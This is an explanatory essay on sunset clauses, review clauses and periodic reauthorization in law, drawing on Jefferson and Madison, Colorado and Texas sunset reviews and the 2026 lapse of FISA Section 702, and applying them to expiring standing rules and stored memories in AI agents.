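# Sunset clauses and periodic reauthorization as models for expiring standing rules in AI agents

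## What is a sunset clause, and what is a standing rule for an AI agent?

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, a power or a public body on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to surveillance powers, tax cuts, weapons bans and licensing boards, hoping that the deadline will prompt a review of whether each is still worth having. Sometimes it does, but sometimes they renew out of habit.

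People who use AI agents face the same problem on a small, private scale. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks, such as answering mail, paying bills or changing files, without a person approving every step. Its users give it lasting instructions, and in November it may still be making payments under an instruction that made sense in March.

### Four legal terms

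An ordinary law stays in force until a legislature repeals it, but a law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) observes that this is the only legal difference, since temporary and permanent laws "differ only in their respective default rules". For example, the US Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 with a provision that ended the ban after ten years. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress passed no such law, and the ban lapsed without a vote for repeal. A rule lapses when it ends because nobody renewed it, whether or not anyone wanted it to end.

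A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it requires someone to evaluate a rule by a certain date but leaves the rule in force whatever happens. The official notes to Britain's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* define both devices, because ministers there may use either. Under a typical review clause in *The Animal Welfare (Licensing of Activities Involving Animals) (England) Regulations 2018*, the Secretary of State had to publish a first review before 1 October 2023 and must publish another at least every five years. A late or damning report does not by itself end the licensing rules. Under the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*, ministers who make certain regulations affecting business must either include a review clause or publish a statement that a review is not appropriate. The Welsh statute on the *Interpretation and Operation of Welsh Legislation*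 expressly allows a regulation to include both a review clause and a sunset clause.

A general sunset law puts a whole class of agencies or regulations on a fixed expiry schedule, so nobody has to remember to write a date into each one. Colorado has the oldest modern American sunset law, and *The Sunset Process* (Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, 2026) describes how it works now. A state office evaluates each regulatory agency on the schedule and reports by 15 October of the year before the agency's end date. A legislative committee then holds a public hearing, where the office must show that the public needs the agency if it wants the agency to continue. The legislature must pass a bill to keep the agency, for at most 15 years. If no bill passes, the agency has one year to wind up its affairs. A committee that wants to end an agency can decline to introduce a bill.

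Reauthorization is the act, usually a vote, that continues something due to expire. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Congress last reauthorized it on 20 April 2024, for two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). When the two years ran out, the parties could not agree on terms. Congress first passed a ten-day extension, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. A short-term extension like this is a brief renewal that postpones the decision. In June the House rejected another temporary measure by 218 to 198, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, and the authority lapsed on 12 June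 2026.

The surveillance continued after the statute lapsed. A special court approves the collection a year at a time, and KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that an approved year may run its course even if the statute behind it expires. The court gave its latest approval in March, so the agencies can continue until March 2027, the date given in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, still described the authority as lapsed and its renewal as undecided. The fallback is whatever applies after a rule expires and before anyone decides on it. Here it was roughly nine more months of the same activity.

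### From Jefferson's nineteen years to Colorado

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that no law should outlast the generation that made it. The earth belongs to the living, he wrote, so one generation has no right to bind the next with its debts or laws. Using the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that half of all people over 21 alive at any given moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, he reasoned, the majority that could have consented to a law no longer exists. He concluded that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that anyone who enforces it for longer does so by force and without right.

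Jefferson argued that a law that expires by itself is easier to get rid of than one that needs a majority to repeal it. Although the living can repeal any law they dislike, he thought repeal was much harder than it sounds. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions and bribery get in the way, and every legislative proposal has to pass various checks.

Madison's polite reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, raised several objections. A constitution that needed periodic renewal might leave the country with no government if the renewal came late. Some debts pay for things that benefit people not yet born, such as repelling an invasion, and those people can fairly inherit part of the bill. Madison also worried about ordinary laws because most property rights rest on them. A missed renewal would wipe out those rights and set people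 who wanted the old arrangement against people who wanted a new one, and property would lose value as each deadline approached. To Jefferson's best point, that bad laws are hard to repeal, Madison answered that the same obstacles make it just as hard to renew a good law in time. His solution was tacit assent, meaning that a law continues as long as nobody positively objects.

Madison accepted that end dates were useful in particular cases, and Gersen recounts that he got one into the Impost Act, an early revenue law, in the First Congress. His disagreement with Jefferson over what should happen to a law when nobody acts has outlasted Jefferson's figure of nineteen years. Jefferson thought the law should end, and Madison thought that in most cases it should stay. Anyone who writes a rule has to choose whether it ends or stays in force by default.

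Temporary laws were common in the colonial legislatures and the early Congresses, but the name "sunset" and the systematic version came much later. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976 (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning Regulatory Agencies, and Establishing a System for the Periodic Review*). Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, says its Colorado members drafted the law, and LegiSource's *Sunset Review* reports the state regulatory department's claim that Colorado also coined the term. Six years later, *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a survey for Common Cause, counted 35 states with such laws, though one of them, North Carolina, had already dropped the automatic termination.

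### Standing rules for AI agents

A standing rule is an instruction, permission or prohibition that an AI agent applies to future tasks until someone changes it. For example, "Always book the quiet coach" is a standing rule, while "Book me a train on Friday" is a one-off task. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it follows.

Standing rules are stored in several places, and principals do not always know about all of them. Some are in instruction files, and AAIF's *Agent memory*, a survey of current designs, describes two common ones. AGENTS.md gives coding agents a project's conventions, and CLAUDE.md does the same for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Chat assistants have custom instructions, a settings field whose text is included in every conversation. Scheduled tasks are standing rules too, since "send the sales figures every Monday" runs until somebody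 cancels it. So are standing permissions, which a user grants by telling the agent it may do something from now on without asking.

Stored memories are the awkward case because often nobody wrote them as rules. Claude Code can keep notes on corrections and preferences, and Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and files them under a user or an organisation. AAIF points out that such a system can store a temporary project constraint as a standing requirement. If a user picks Python for one prototype, for example, the software may record it as a lasting preference. As files fill up, current guidance ends up next to old decisions, duplicated facts and leftover debugging notes. Anyone can still read the file, but it becomes harder to know which lines to trust.

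Both statutes and agents' instructions can outlive their reasons while people or programs go on obeying them. WVU's *There Goes the Sun* gives an extreme example. From 1264 the University of Oxford made everyone who took a Master of Arts degree swear never to be reconciled with a man named Henry Symeonis. By 1608 an antiquary was explaining the oath with a mistaken story about a faked degree. The university considered dropping the oath in 1651 but kept it without giving a clear justification. It abolished the oath in 1827 because nobody understood it any more. The keeper of the university's archives didn't find the reason until 1912. Symeonis had been found guilty of murdering a student in 1242, and the university resented the king's order to let him come back.

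People complain about pointless rules and quietly stop following some of them, but it would be unwise to count on an agent to do the same. AAIF reports results from STALE, a test of 400 scenarios in which later evidence makes a stored memory invalid without contradicting it outright. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2 percent of the time, though later models may well do better. The more telling result is a gap between recognising that information was out of date and acting on that recognition afterwards.

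Take an agent that handles correspondence, files and small payments for an office. Its principal has given it four standing rules:

- "Pay this supplier's invoices under $500 without asking." This is a permission. It rests on the supplier being reliable and the sums being small, and either can stop being true. If the rule outlives its reason, money leaves the account. If it lapses too early, the agent goes back to asking, which is a nuisance.
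- "Never delete anything from the archive." This is a prohibition, and the risk runs the other way. Keeping it too long costs storage, and perhaps means holding records that the office ought to have destroyed. If it lapses unnoticed, the agent may delete something that nobody can get back.
- "Use British spelling." A preference. Little depends on it in either direction, and a yearly request to confirm it would probably irritate the principal more than a few stray American spellings.
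- "Copy Dana on messages to the bank until the audit ends." This rule already contains its own end, but the end is an event and has no date. Unless someone tells the agent that the audit is over, Dana may go on receiving the bank correspondence long after she has any business reading it.

A single expiry date for all four would suit none of them very well. Madison's worry about lapsing property rights applies most strongly to the archive rule, and Jefferson's worry about laws that nobody gets round to repealing applies to Dana.

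### Telling real reconsideration from routine renewal

An expiry date is supposed to produce a fresh decision. Alexander Hamilton defended the American constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that it would make legislators deliberate again, come to a new resolution and vote on it in front of their constituents. Gersen, who quotes the passage, calls this assumption plausible but "by no means obviously correct", since a renewal debate might be less thorough than the original one.

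The renewal rate alone doesn't show whether a panel reviews rules carefully, because good rules should be renewed. Suppose that 100 rules expire and 95 of them deserve to stay. A careful panel renews those 95. A panel that approves everything renews all 100, which is a similar rate. A panel that ends the five rules with the fewest supporters also renews 95, though it may well have ended rules that deserved to stay.

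Three better tests are whether anyone gathered evidence on how the rule had worked, whether anyone considered an alternative, and whether any rules changed or ended over a series of such decisions. Real reconsideration is a renewal decision in which people examined evidence and might realistically have changed or ended the rule. A renewal is routine when there was no new evidence, no alternative was considered, and the outcome had no real chance of being different.

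British review clauses include the first two tests. Anyone reviewing the animal licensing regulations must state their objectives, assess how far the regulations achieve them, and consider whether the objectives are still appropriate and, if so, whether less onerous rules could achieve them. This review is required even though the regulations have no expiry date. The reverse happened at Oxford in 1651, when ending the oath was under consideration but the university apparently did not find out what the oath was for. Since reconsideration and the threat of expiry can each occur without the other, evidence is needed to show whether the threat adds anything.

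The third test has to look at a series of decisions, since a thorough review may leave a single sound rule unchanged. It also has to count amendments. Stephens found that the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies between 1976 and the early 1980s. They terminated almost one in five, modified about one in three and recreated fewer than half with little or no change. Counting only terminations, which Stephens calls "the wrong yardstick", would miss most of these changes. The figures deserve some caution, because they come from a questionnaire to the officials who ran the reviews, and Common Cause had campaigned for the laws. Leaving out one state that recreated a very large number of agencies unchanged also raises the share of modified agencies from a third to almost half.

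A rule can also expire without anybody having reconsidered it. Congress had argued for months over an alternative that would require officials to get a warrant before searching Americans' messages in the Section 702 database. But the authority lapsed largely because of a personnel dispute. WSOC-TV reports that Democrats withheld their votes in June because of President Trump's choice of an acting intelligence director.

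For the office agent's owner, reconsidering a rule may take only seconds longer than renewing it routinely. If the agent asks once a year whether to keep paying the supplier, and she taps "yes" while talking to someone else, she has renewed the rule routinely. Suppose instead she sees that the agent paid 31 invoices, that nine were for between $450 and $499, and that the supplier changed its bank details in June, and she can lower the limit as easily as tap "yes". Then she has reconsidered the rule, even if she leaves it unchanged.

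## Why would an expiry date change what people decide?

People who favour expiry dates expect those who review a rule when it expires to know more than those who wrote it. They also expect the burden of acting to shift from the rule's opponents, who would otherwise have to get it repealed, to its supporters, who must get it renewed. Gersen based his case for temporary legislation on both expectations and openly discussed how they could fail.

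### Gersen's case for deciding twice

Passing a law takes time, bargaining and votes. Supporters of a permanent law do most of this work at the start. Afterwards they only have to block repeal, which is nearly always easier than passing something. Supporters of a temporary law probably have less work at the start, since opponents give way more readily on something that will end, but they have to work to renew it when it expires. Gersen thinks nobody can say in general which kind of law takes more effort in total. He is much surer that a sunset clause moves some of the work to a later legislature.

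The length of a law's term affects how people behave before it expires. If a law ends after three years, few opponents will bother to campaign for its repeal in the second, because blocking renewal is easier. With a ten-year term, both sides will probably behave for most of the decade as though the law were permanent.

An expiry date also takes some control away from whoever runs the later legislature. According to a count Gersen cites, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs in 1992. When the Price-Anderson Act on nuclear liability was about to expire, one committee aide complained that "we are not the masters of our own fates". A chair who would rather leave an awkward law alone can't easily do so if it is about to end.

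An expiry date also gives legislators a chance to use newer information. Those who return to a law after five years should know at least as much about it as those who passed it, and are more likely to choose well if they use that knowledge. Gersen thinks this matters most after a frightening event. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic), so they tend to overestimate the risk of whatever has just happened. Legislators under that pressure will pass something anyway, and sometimes they should. A temporary law postpones the long commitment until the alarm has faded, though it doesn't correct anyone's beliefs.

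Gersen's example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government backed insurers against terrorism losses for three years. The reinsurance market had already largely recovered from the September 11 attacks by the time Congress passed the act, and Gersen suspects the law was unnecessary. If he is right, the three-year limit gave Congress a chance to recognize that.

Repeated decisions may also make lobbyists more honest. A lobbyist who needs only one favour can hide inconvenient facts, but one who has to come back in three years may meet legislators who remember being misled. Venture capitalists invest in stages for a similar reason, since founders who want the next payment have to show what they did with the last one.

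Gersen cautions that an expiry date does little good if the first decision was right. Supporters have to win the same fight twice, and opponents get an easy chance to end a good law. The renewal debate may also be careless, or legislators may ignore what they learn. Congress, for example, extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring.

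Even the evidence from a trial period can mislead. Suppose a legislature suspends capital gains tax for two years to see whether people sell more assets. They probably will, because they will want to sell before the tax returns, and legislators may conclude that a permanent cut would work just as well. If a temporary rule instead requires costly changes, firms may put off the expense and wait for the rule to end, which makes it look less effective than a permanent version would have been. Gersen therefore expects legislators to learn more from temporary laws when the missing knowledge comes from outside, such as from scientific research, than when it comes from watching how people respond to the law itself.

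### What a different default does

A small model separates the effect of the default from the effect of better information. The owner of the office agent has a list of standing rules. Let v be what a rule is worth to her over the next year, compared with not having it, and let c be what it costs her to cancel or renew it. Suppose c is $20, or about half an hour of her time.

If rules persist, she cancels one only when it does more than $20 of harm, that is, when v is below −c. If rules expire, she renews one only when it is worth more than $20, that is, when v is above c. Four rules show the difference:

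| Value of the rule (v) | If rules persist | If rules expire |
|---|---|---|
| +$100 | It stays: +$100 | She renews it: +$80 |
| +$5 | It stays: +$5 | It lapses: $0 |
| −$5 | It stays: −$5 | It lapses: $0 |
| −$100 | She cancels it: −$20 | It lapses: $0 |
| Total | +$80 | +$80 |

The expiry date changes which rules she ends up with only in the two middle rows, where v lies between −c and c and little is at stake. She keeps the very good rule and loses the very bad one either way, and the only difference is whether she has to act to get that result.

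The totals match because this list has bad rules to balance the good ones. Most lists probably don't. Suppose instead that 95 of the 100 rules are each worth well over $20 and the other five each do well over $20 of harm. If rules persist, she spends $100 cancelling the five bad ones. If they expire, she spends $1,900 renewing the 95 good ones. She ends up with the same 95 rules either way, so the expiry dates cost her an extra $1,800.

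That is a poor result for sunset clauses, but it assumes that she already knows what each rule is worth. The trouble with old rules is usually that nobody has checked. So suppose instead that a rule has a 70 percent chance of still being worth $100 and a 30 percent chance of having turned into one that loses $100. On average it is worth $40. Finding out would cost her $5, but she never checks a rule unless something prompts her. Her expected result depends on what happens next:

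- The rule persists and she doesn't check it: $40.
- The rule expires and she renews it without checking: $40 less the $20 cost of renewal, or $20.
- The rule expires and she checks first. She pays $5, renews the rule if it is good and lets it lapse if it is bad: 0.7 × $80 − $5, or $51.

The expiry date gains her $11 if it makes her check and loses her $20 if it doesn't. With these costs and stakes, even a date that always makes her check gains her money only if the chance that the rule has gone bad is above roughly 21 percent. If she would renew a rule without checking it, the date adds value only if it makes her learn something about the rule. Rules that look nearly worthless are different because they lapse without anyone checking. That is the right outcome on average, though it occasionally ends a rule worth keeping.

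She would do better still if she checked the rule without any threat of expiry. She would pay $5, keep a good rule for free and spend $20 cancelling a bad one, for an expected net gain of $59. A review clause offers the same result if somebody carries out the review and acts on it. The case for a sunset clause therefore rests on the claim that people will skip or ignore a review unless the rule is about to end.

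The model also assigns a value of zero to having no rule, which is often wrong for laws. When a temporary tax rate ends, an older rate may return. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on this underlying permanent policy and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. So v is the rule's value minus the value of its fallback. A mediocre law is worth renewing if its fallback is terrible, so a vote to renew it doesn't show that anybody thought it was good.

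### Who turns up at the deadline

The owner both benefits from her rules and bears their burdens. With legislation, some people benefit and others bear the burdens, and the two groups are not equally able to show up and argue. Hamilton expected deadlines to help the critics. In a passage Gersen quotes, he predicted that whenever army funding came up for renewal, the opposition party would rouse public attention and warn the community of any excess.

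Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, expected the reverse. For the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, they reviewed the literature and compared the use of sunset and review clauses in nine countries and the European Union. They concede that, in principle, a sunset clause shifts the burden of proof to those who want a regulation. But a regulation usually exists because influential people wanted it. These may include a ministry, a specialist agency, politicians and interest groups, who have expertise and know how to work together. This "anti-termination coalition" mobilises as the deadline approaches, while officials whose job is to reduce regulation have no natural allies of similar strength.

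A rule might bring one firm $500 a year and cost each of 1,000 customers $1, for a net loss of $500. If taking part in the renewal debate costs $20, the firm will take part to protect its $500, but no customer will spend $20 to save $1. The firm wins renewal, and the only effect of the expiry date is that the firm has spent $20. If the rule had been permanent, no customer would have campaigned for repeal either.

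The effect of an expiry date also depends on what reviewers measure. For a workplace safety rule, they might ask whether accidents fell, or what the rule costs employers. The safety ministry and its experts will have most of the evidence on accidents, so a review of accidents alone strengthens the rule's defenders. Evidence on compliance costs gives opponents a basis for their arguments. Wegrich and colleagues found that evaluations under sunset and review clauses mainly covered benefits, and concluded that the clauses had so far done little to reduce regulatory burdens.

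They wanted to keep sunset clauses, but also to require every evaluation to count costs and to build strong government bodies that work across departments and can design, test and enforce the reviews. They doubted that a deadline would change the balance of power without both. This is a good answer to their own objection, because it gives the customers in the example someone who is paid to represent them. But v in the model is benefit minus cost, so a review that measured only costs would be as lopsided as one that measured only benefits. The British review of the animal licensing rules comes closer to what is needed because it covers both.

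The evidence for the objection is weaker than its logic suggests. Much of it comes from studies of failed attempts to end policies, where the policies' defenders were bound to look strong. Wegrich and colleagues themselves noted a substantial lack of empirical evidence on how sunset clauses work. They also judged the clauses by whether regulation became less burdensome, so a reader who thinks most safety rules are worth the burden could see nothing wrong with the same renewals.

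Another objection concerns the legislators. Kysar's *Lasting legislation* (2011) argued that sunset provisions lack their claimed benefits and harm the political process. Elsewhere she has pointed out that a legislator can use a looming expiry to extract concessions from an interest group that depends on the law. The group comes back every few years, as Gersen hoped, but it may bring campaign money as well as information. Fagan and Faure's *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* (2011) found her position compelling for tax but too broadly applied. Tax breaks suit her argument unusually well because the people who gain from one know exactly what its renewal is worth to them.

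### Does "temporary" make a rule easier to accept?

An expiry date can also change the initial decision on whether to pass a law. *Short-to medium-term residual effects* (2013), a chapter of the book *Law and the Limits of Government*, lists reduced opposition from citizens among the reasons for temporary laws. An opponent has less to fear from a law she expects to last five years, and she gets another chance to defeat it.

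Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tested whether a sunset provision helps a bill pass, using a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31 percent of the bills had some time limit. Of these, 13 percent passed, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a sponsor may add an end date when a bill is already in trouble. To address this, Fagan and Bilgel used the legislator's number of children, which they expected to affect the use of sunset provisions but to have no other bearing on whether bills pass. They estimated an average effect of 60 percent, and about 20 percent for bills that already had a sunset provision.

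A rise of sixty percentage points would be hard to reconcile with passage rates of 5 and 13 percent, so the estimates make more sense as relative increases. A sixty percent increase would raise a bill's chance of passing from 5 to 8 percent. A positive effect is plausible, but its estimated size depends on an odd assumption. Older members may have more children and also more seniority, and some of the estimated effect of the sunset provision would then be due to seniority.

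Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tried to find out what happens in people's minds. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults through Amazon's MTurk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read about one proposed law and rated it on seven-point scales. Underhill and Ayres randomly varied three things:

- The law dealt either with drug overdoses or with the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities.
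- It was liberal, neutral or conservative. The conservative overdose law, for instance, raised penalties for drug possession, and the liberal one legalised supervised places to use drugs.
- It had no end date, an ordinary sunset clause of five years, or a conditional one, under which the law would expire after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked.

They expected the clauses to raise support generally, and the clauses did not. Averaged over all the laws, neither kind moved support by even a tenth of a point. The effect appeared only on one side:

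| Average support (1 to 7) | No sunset clause | Ordinary | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals on conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives on liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals on liberal laws | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives on conservative laws | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

An expiry date softened liberals' opposition to conservative laws, but not conservatives' opposition to liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, a willingness to compromise that the other side doesn't return. The result is fragile because they had not predicted it, had planned the sample size for the whole group rather than for liberals and conservatives separately, and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Both laws also pursued goals that liberals tend to care about more. A study of border security, or one of legislators, might produce different results.

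Even among liberals, average acceptance stayed below the middle of the scale, though describing the law as temporary raised it by about half a point. That increase could still matter in a close vote, where a sponsor needs to win over only a few reluctant people. The conditional clause was the only version that made the law's survival depend on whether it had worked, but its advantage over the ordinary clause, if any, was not statistically significant. Participants seem to have responded to the end date, with the condition adding little.

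Expiry dates were thus linked to more bills passing in Congress, but not to a general rise in public support. Both findings can be true because an end date can help a bill pass without persuading anybody, as the 2017 tax cuts show. According to Underhill and Ayres, the cuts were officially projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a private watchdog, estimated that they would have cost $2.2 trillion if none had been due to expire. The lower figure helped the bill qualify for a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where it passed without a single Democratic vote.

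Accepting a rule because it is temporary makes sense only if the rule really will end if it fails. In the experiment, participants who read about a sunset clause thought Congress was less likely to keep an ineffective law. Conservatives thought Congress was more likely to keep such a law than liberals did, rating the chance at 3.60 out of 7, against 2.93. Underhill and Ayres suggest that conservatives may be more aware of how routinely Congress extends tax cuts.

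By making bills easier to pass, end dates can leave a country with more laws, even though they are meant to clear laws out. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 bills would pass as permanent laws, but 80 would pass with end dates. If the legislature later renews more than 50 of those 80, it will have more laws in force than if it had never used end dates, leaving aside repeals.

### What an expired rule leaves behind

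Fagan (2013) argued in *After the sunset* that the effects of a temporary rule often continue after it expires. Some compliance never depended on enforcement, and organisations that have rearranged themselves around a law may stay that way. If an emergency rule makes every office log its visitors for two years, visitors may go on signing in afterwards because the book is still on the desk and the receptionist is used to it. People who accept a temporary rule usually assume that its effects will stop when it does.

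If 90 percent of a rule's effect would survive its expiry, only a tenth of v is at stake in the renewal. It is then sensible to let a rule worth $100 lapse, because that loses $10 and renewing it would cost $20. But when a rule that does $100 of harm lapses, only $10 of the harm ends. The other $90 continues until somebody notices the habit and changes it, with no rule left to repeal and no deadline to prompt them. A reviewer who compares the months before and after the lapse may also see almost no difference and wrongly conclude that the rule never had any effect.

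## Do agencies and spending programmes get a real review when their authority runs out?

Whether an agency or programme gets a real review seems to depend on whether somebody has the job of gathering evidence beforehand, and on whether anything shuts down when its authority runs out. Texas investigates an agency for almost two years before its expiry date, and the agency closes if the legislature does nothing. The US Congress also puts expiry dates on hundreds of spending programmes, but it keeps funding many of them after those dates have passed.

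### The Texas process

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out how the process runs today. The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public, and a permanent staff does most of the work. It has 134 agencies and other bodies on its schedule and reaches about 22 of them every two years, so each normally comes up once in 12 years. A review goes through five stages:

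1. The agency writes a self-evaluation. It describes its mission and programmes, supplies performance data and names problems it thinks the legislature could fix. The commission posts the document online.
2. The staff investigate. They take comments from the public in confidence at this stage, so a plumber can complain about the plumbing board without the board finding out. They then publish a report with recommendations.
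3. The commission holds a public hearing. The staff present their report, the agency responds, and anyone may testify. At a second meeting the members vote on what to recommend.
4. A legislator files a sunset bill containing the recommendations. It goes through committees, both houses and the governor like any other bill, and legislators can strike recommendations out or add their own.
5. If the bill becomes law, the agency continues, typically for another 12 years. If it fails, the law abolishes the agency, which may carry on business for up to a year while it winds down. The legislature can also move its work to another agency.

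The Texas review takes nearly two years, the commission's deputy director told the state comptroller's magazine (Mulverhill 2017, *The Texas Sunset Review Process*). For the agencies due in 2027, the staff began work in September 2025, and the legislature will not take up the bills until January 2027.

The process requires reviewers to gather evidence and consider alternatives, which are two of the three tests of real reconsideration. The staff first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. State law lists further questions, including whether the agency duplicates another one and whether it could protect the public in a less burdensome way. For a body that licenses an occupation, they must also ask whether market forces, private certification or another law could do the same job.

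### What the Texas reviews changed

The third test is whether anything changes or ends over a series of decisions. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to about 7 percent of the number of reviews. It abolished another 54, or about 9 percent, and merged them or transferred their work. The commission gives no separate total for agencies continued, but the other 507 reviews, or 84 percent, suggest a rough figure. These percentages are approximate because one review can cover several programmes.

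Some of the changes to surviving agencies were large. In the two sessions before 2025, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses, including cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. The 2018–19 review of the alcohol regulator cut its licences and permits from 75 to 36. It also ended a system that regulated beer and ale separately by alcohol content.

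The second example shows that a thorough procedure can still pass over an outdated law more than once. The commission found that the alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935, so they had survived the first four decades of the sunset process. An agency that comes up every 12 years would normally have had at least two reviews in that time.

Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's statutory recommendations. Mulverhill compares this with a pass rate of about 20 percent for bills in general and calls it a good outcome. The comparison makes the process look somewhat better than it is, because ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators, who can tell which ideas their colleagues will accept, and the recommendations go into a bill that must pass for the agency to survive. A minor reform that would never get a hearing on its own can become law in such a bill.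 That is an advantage of an expiry date, but it also means legislators can pass the bill to keep the agency going without examining every recommendation.

In the 2024–25 cycle, the commission's work produced 100 changes to statutes and 106 management directives, which the commission can issue to agencies without the legislature. The expiry date may still have helped, because an agency has good reason to cooperate with people who may recommend abolishing it. But a strong review clause could give a commission the same power to issue directives, even with no expiry date.

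Texas could provide a good test of what the threat of abolition adds to a review. Its river authorities, which manage water in the state's river basins, go through sunset review but cannot be abolished by it, so for them the process works as a review clause. The commission reviewed four river authorities in the 2024–25 cycle and directed all four to improve their planning and contracting. If the legislature and the agencies acted on recommendations about as often for river authorities as for agencies that might close, the threat would be adding little. A fair comparison would have to account for the different work the two groups do.

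The commission also claims, from its own estimates, to have saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. Much of the recent saving comes from a single requirement that prisons place inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster. Commission staff attribute $147 million to this requirement, but the costs of other recommendations reduce the expected net saving from the 2025 session to $135 million over five years. Nobody will know for some years whether the prisons can place inmates faster.

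### Agencies that nearly closed, and one that did

The Texas Lottery Commission is the clearest recent example of an abolished agency. Reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision of its future. Legislators introduced two sunset bills for it in 2025 and passed neither. The agency ceased to exist on 1 September 2025.

The lottery continued, but the legislature moved it and the regulation of charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, through a separate bill that included many of the reviewers' recommendations. It also gave the lottery a new expiry date of 1 September 2029, much sooner than the usual 12 years, with a limited review beforehand. This was real reconsideration by the three tests, because the legislature had evidence and an alternative, and it took the lottery away from the body that had performed badly.

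The new arrangement may not be better. In 2020–21 the commission reviewed the same licensing department and found that decades of taking on new or troubled programmes had stretched it. The department's sunset bill eliminated 29 unnecessary licences, partly to relieve the strain, but four years later the department took on another troubled programme, the lottery.

Sunset bills failed on two other occasions for agencies that the state evidently wanted to keep. In 2009 the bill for the Texas Department of Transportation did not pass, and the state held a short special session to keep the department going. In 2017 sunset legislation also failed for the Texas Medical Board and four boards that license mental health professionals. Mulverhill reported that July that the governor had called a special session and put the boards' survival at the top of his agenda. The work of all these agencies continues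 today. The Medical Board is due for its next review in 2033, and the legislature has since put the four mental health professions under a single council.

A procedural failure put Texas's highway department and its medical licensing body at risk, though nobody had shown that the state could do without either. Madison had warned Jefferson about this problem of late renewals. Legislators may also be tempted to block a bill that has to pass until they get something unrelated in return. Supporters of sunset laws can argue that these failures prove the threat is real, and that agencies would have no reason to take the reviews seriously if every sunset bill passed automatically.

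The year for winding down made these failures much less dangerous. The agencies would not have closed right after the session, so the governor had time to call the legislature back. In Texas, an agency that isn't renewed therefore carries on as before for another year and then stops. The delay does little harm when an agency ought to close, and it gives people a chance to notice when a bill has failed by accident.

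### How other states fared

The 1982 Common Cause survey, which covered the first few years of sunset laws, found that states had terminated almost one in five of the agencies they reviewed. In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a Mercatus Center study, Baugus and Bose (2015) collected later results from 11 states, for periods that vary by state but mostly fall between 2005 and 2014.

| State | Reviews | Ended | Renewed |
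|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 195 |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 65 |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 45 |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 | 19 |
| Alaska | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Connecticut | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Delaware | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Arizona | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Washington | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Hawaii | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All 11 | 505 | 104 | 401 |

The overall termination rate, 21 percent, is close to the 1982 figure, but Ohio accounts for most of it. Ohio reviews many small boards and temporary committees, and closing a committee that has stopped meeting requires little judgment. Without Ohio, the rate is about 11 percent. Four of the states terminated none of the bodies they reviewed.

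Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 individual reports, a sample they call nonscientific. Of the 12 bodies or laws that survived, seven were significantly changed or had significant changes recommended. Abolishing a board does not always end the regulation it carried out. Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with electric current, because it had too few licensees to pay for a separate board. The state continued to regulate electrolysis through a committee of the nursing board.

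*Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis from Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes most early sunset legislation as "simply rubber-stamped for extension" as soon as it expired. That is hard to reconcile with the 1982 survey, in which more than half of the reviews ended or changed an agency. The description fits Alaska or Connecticut better, though even there, unbroken renewals could mean that the agencies were sound.

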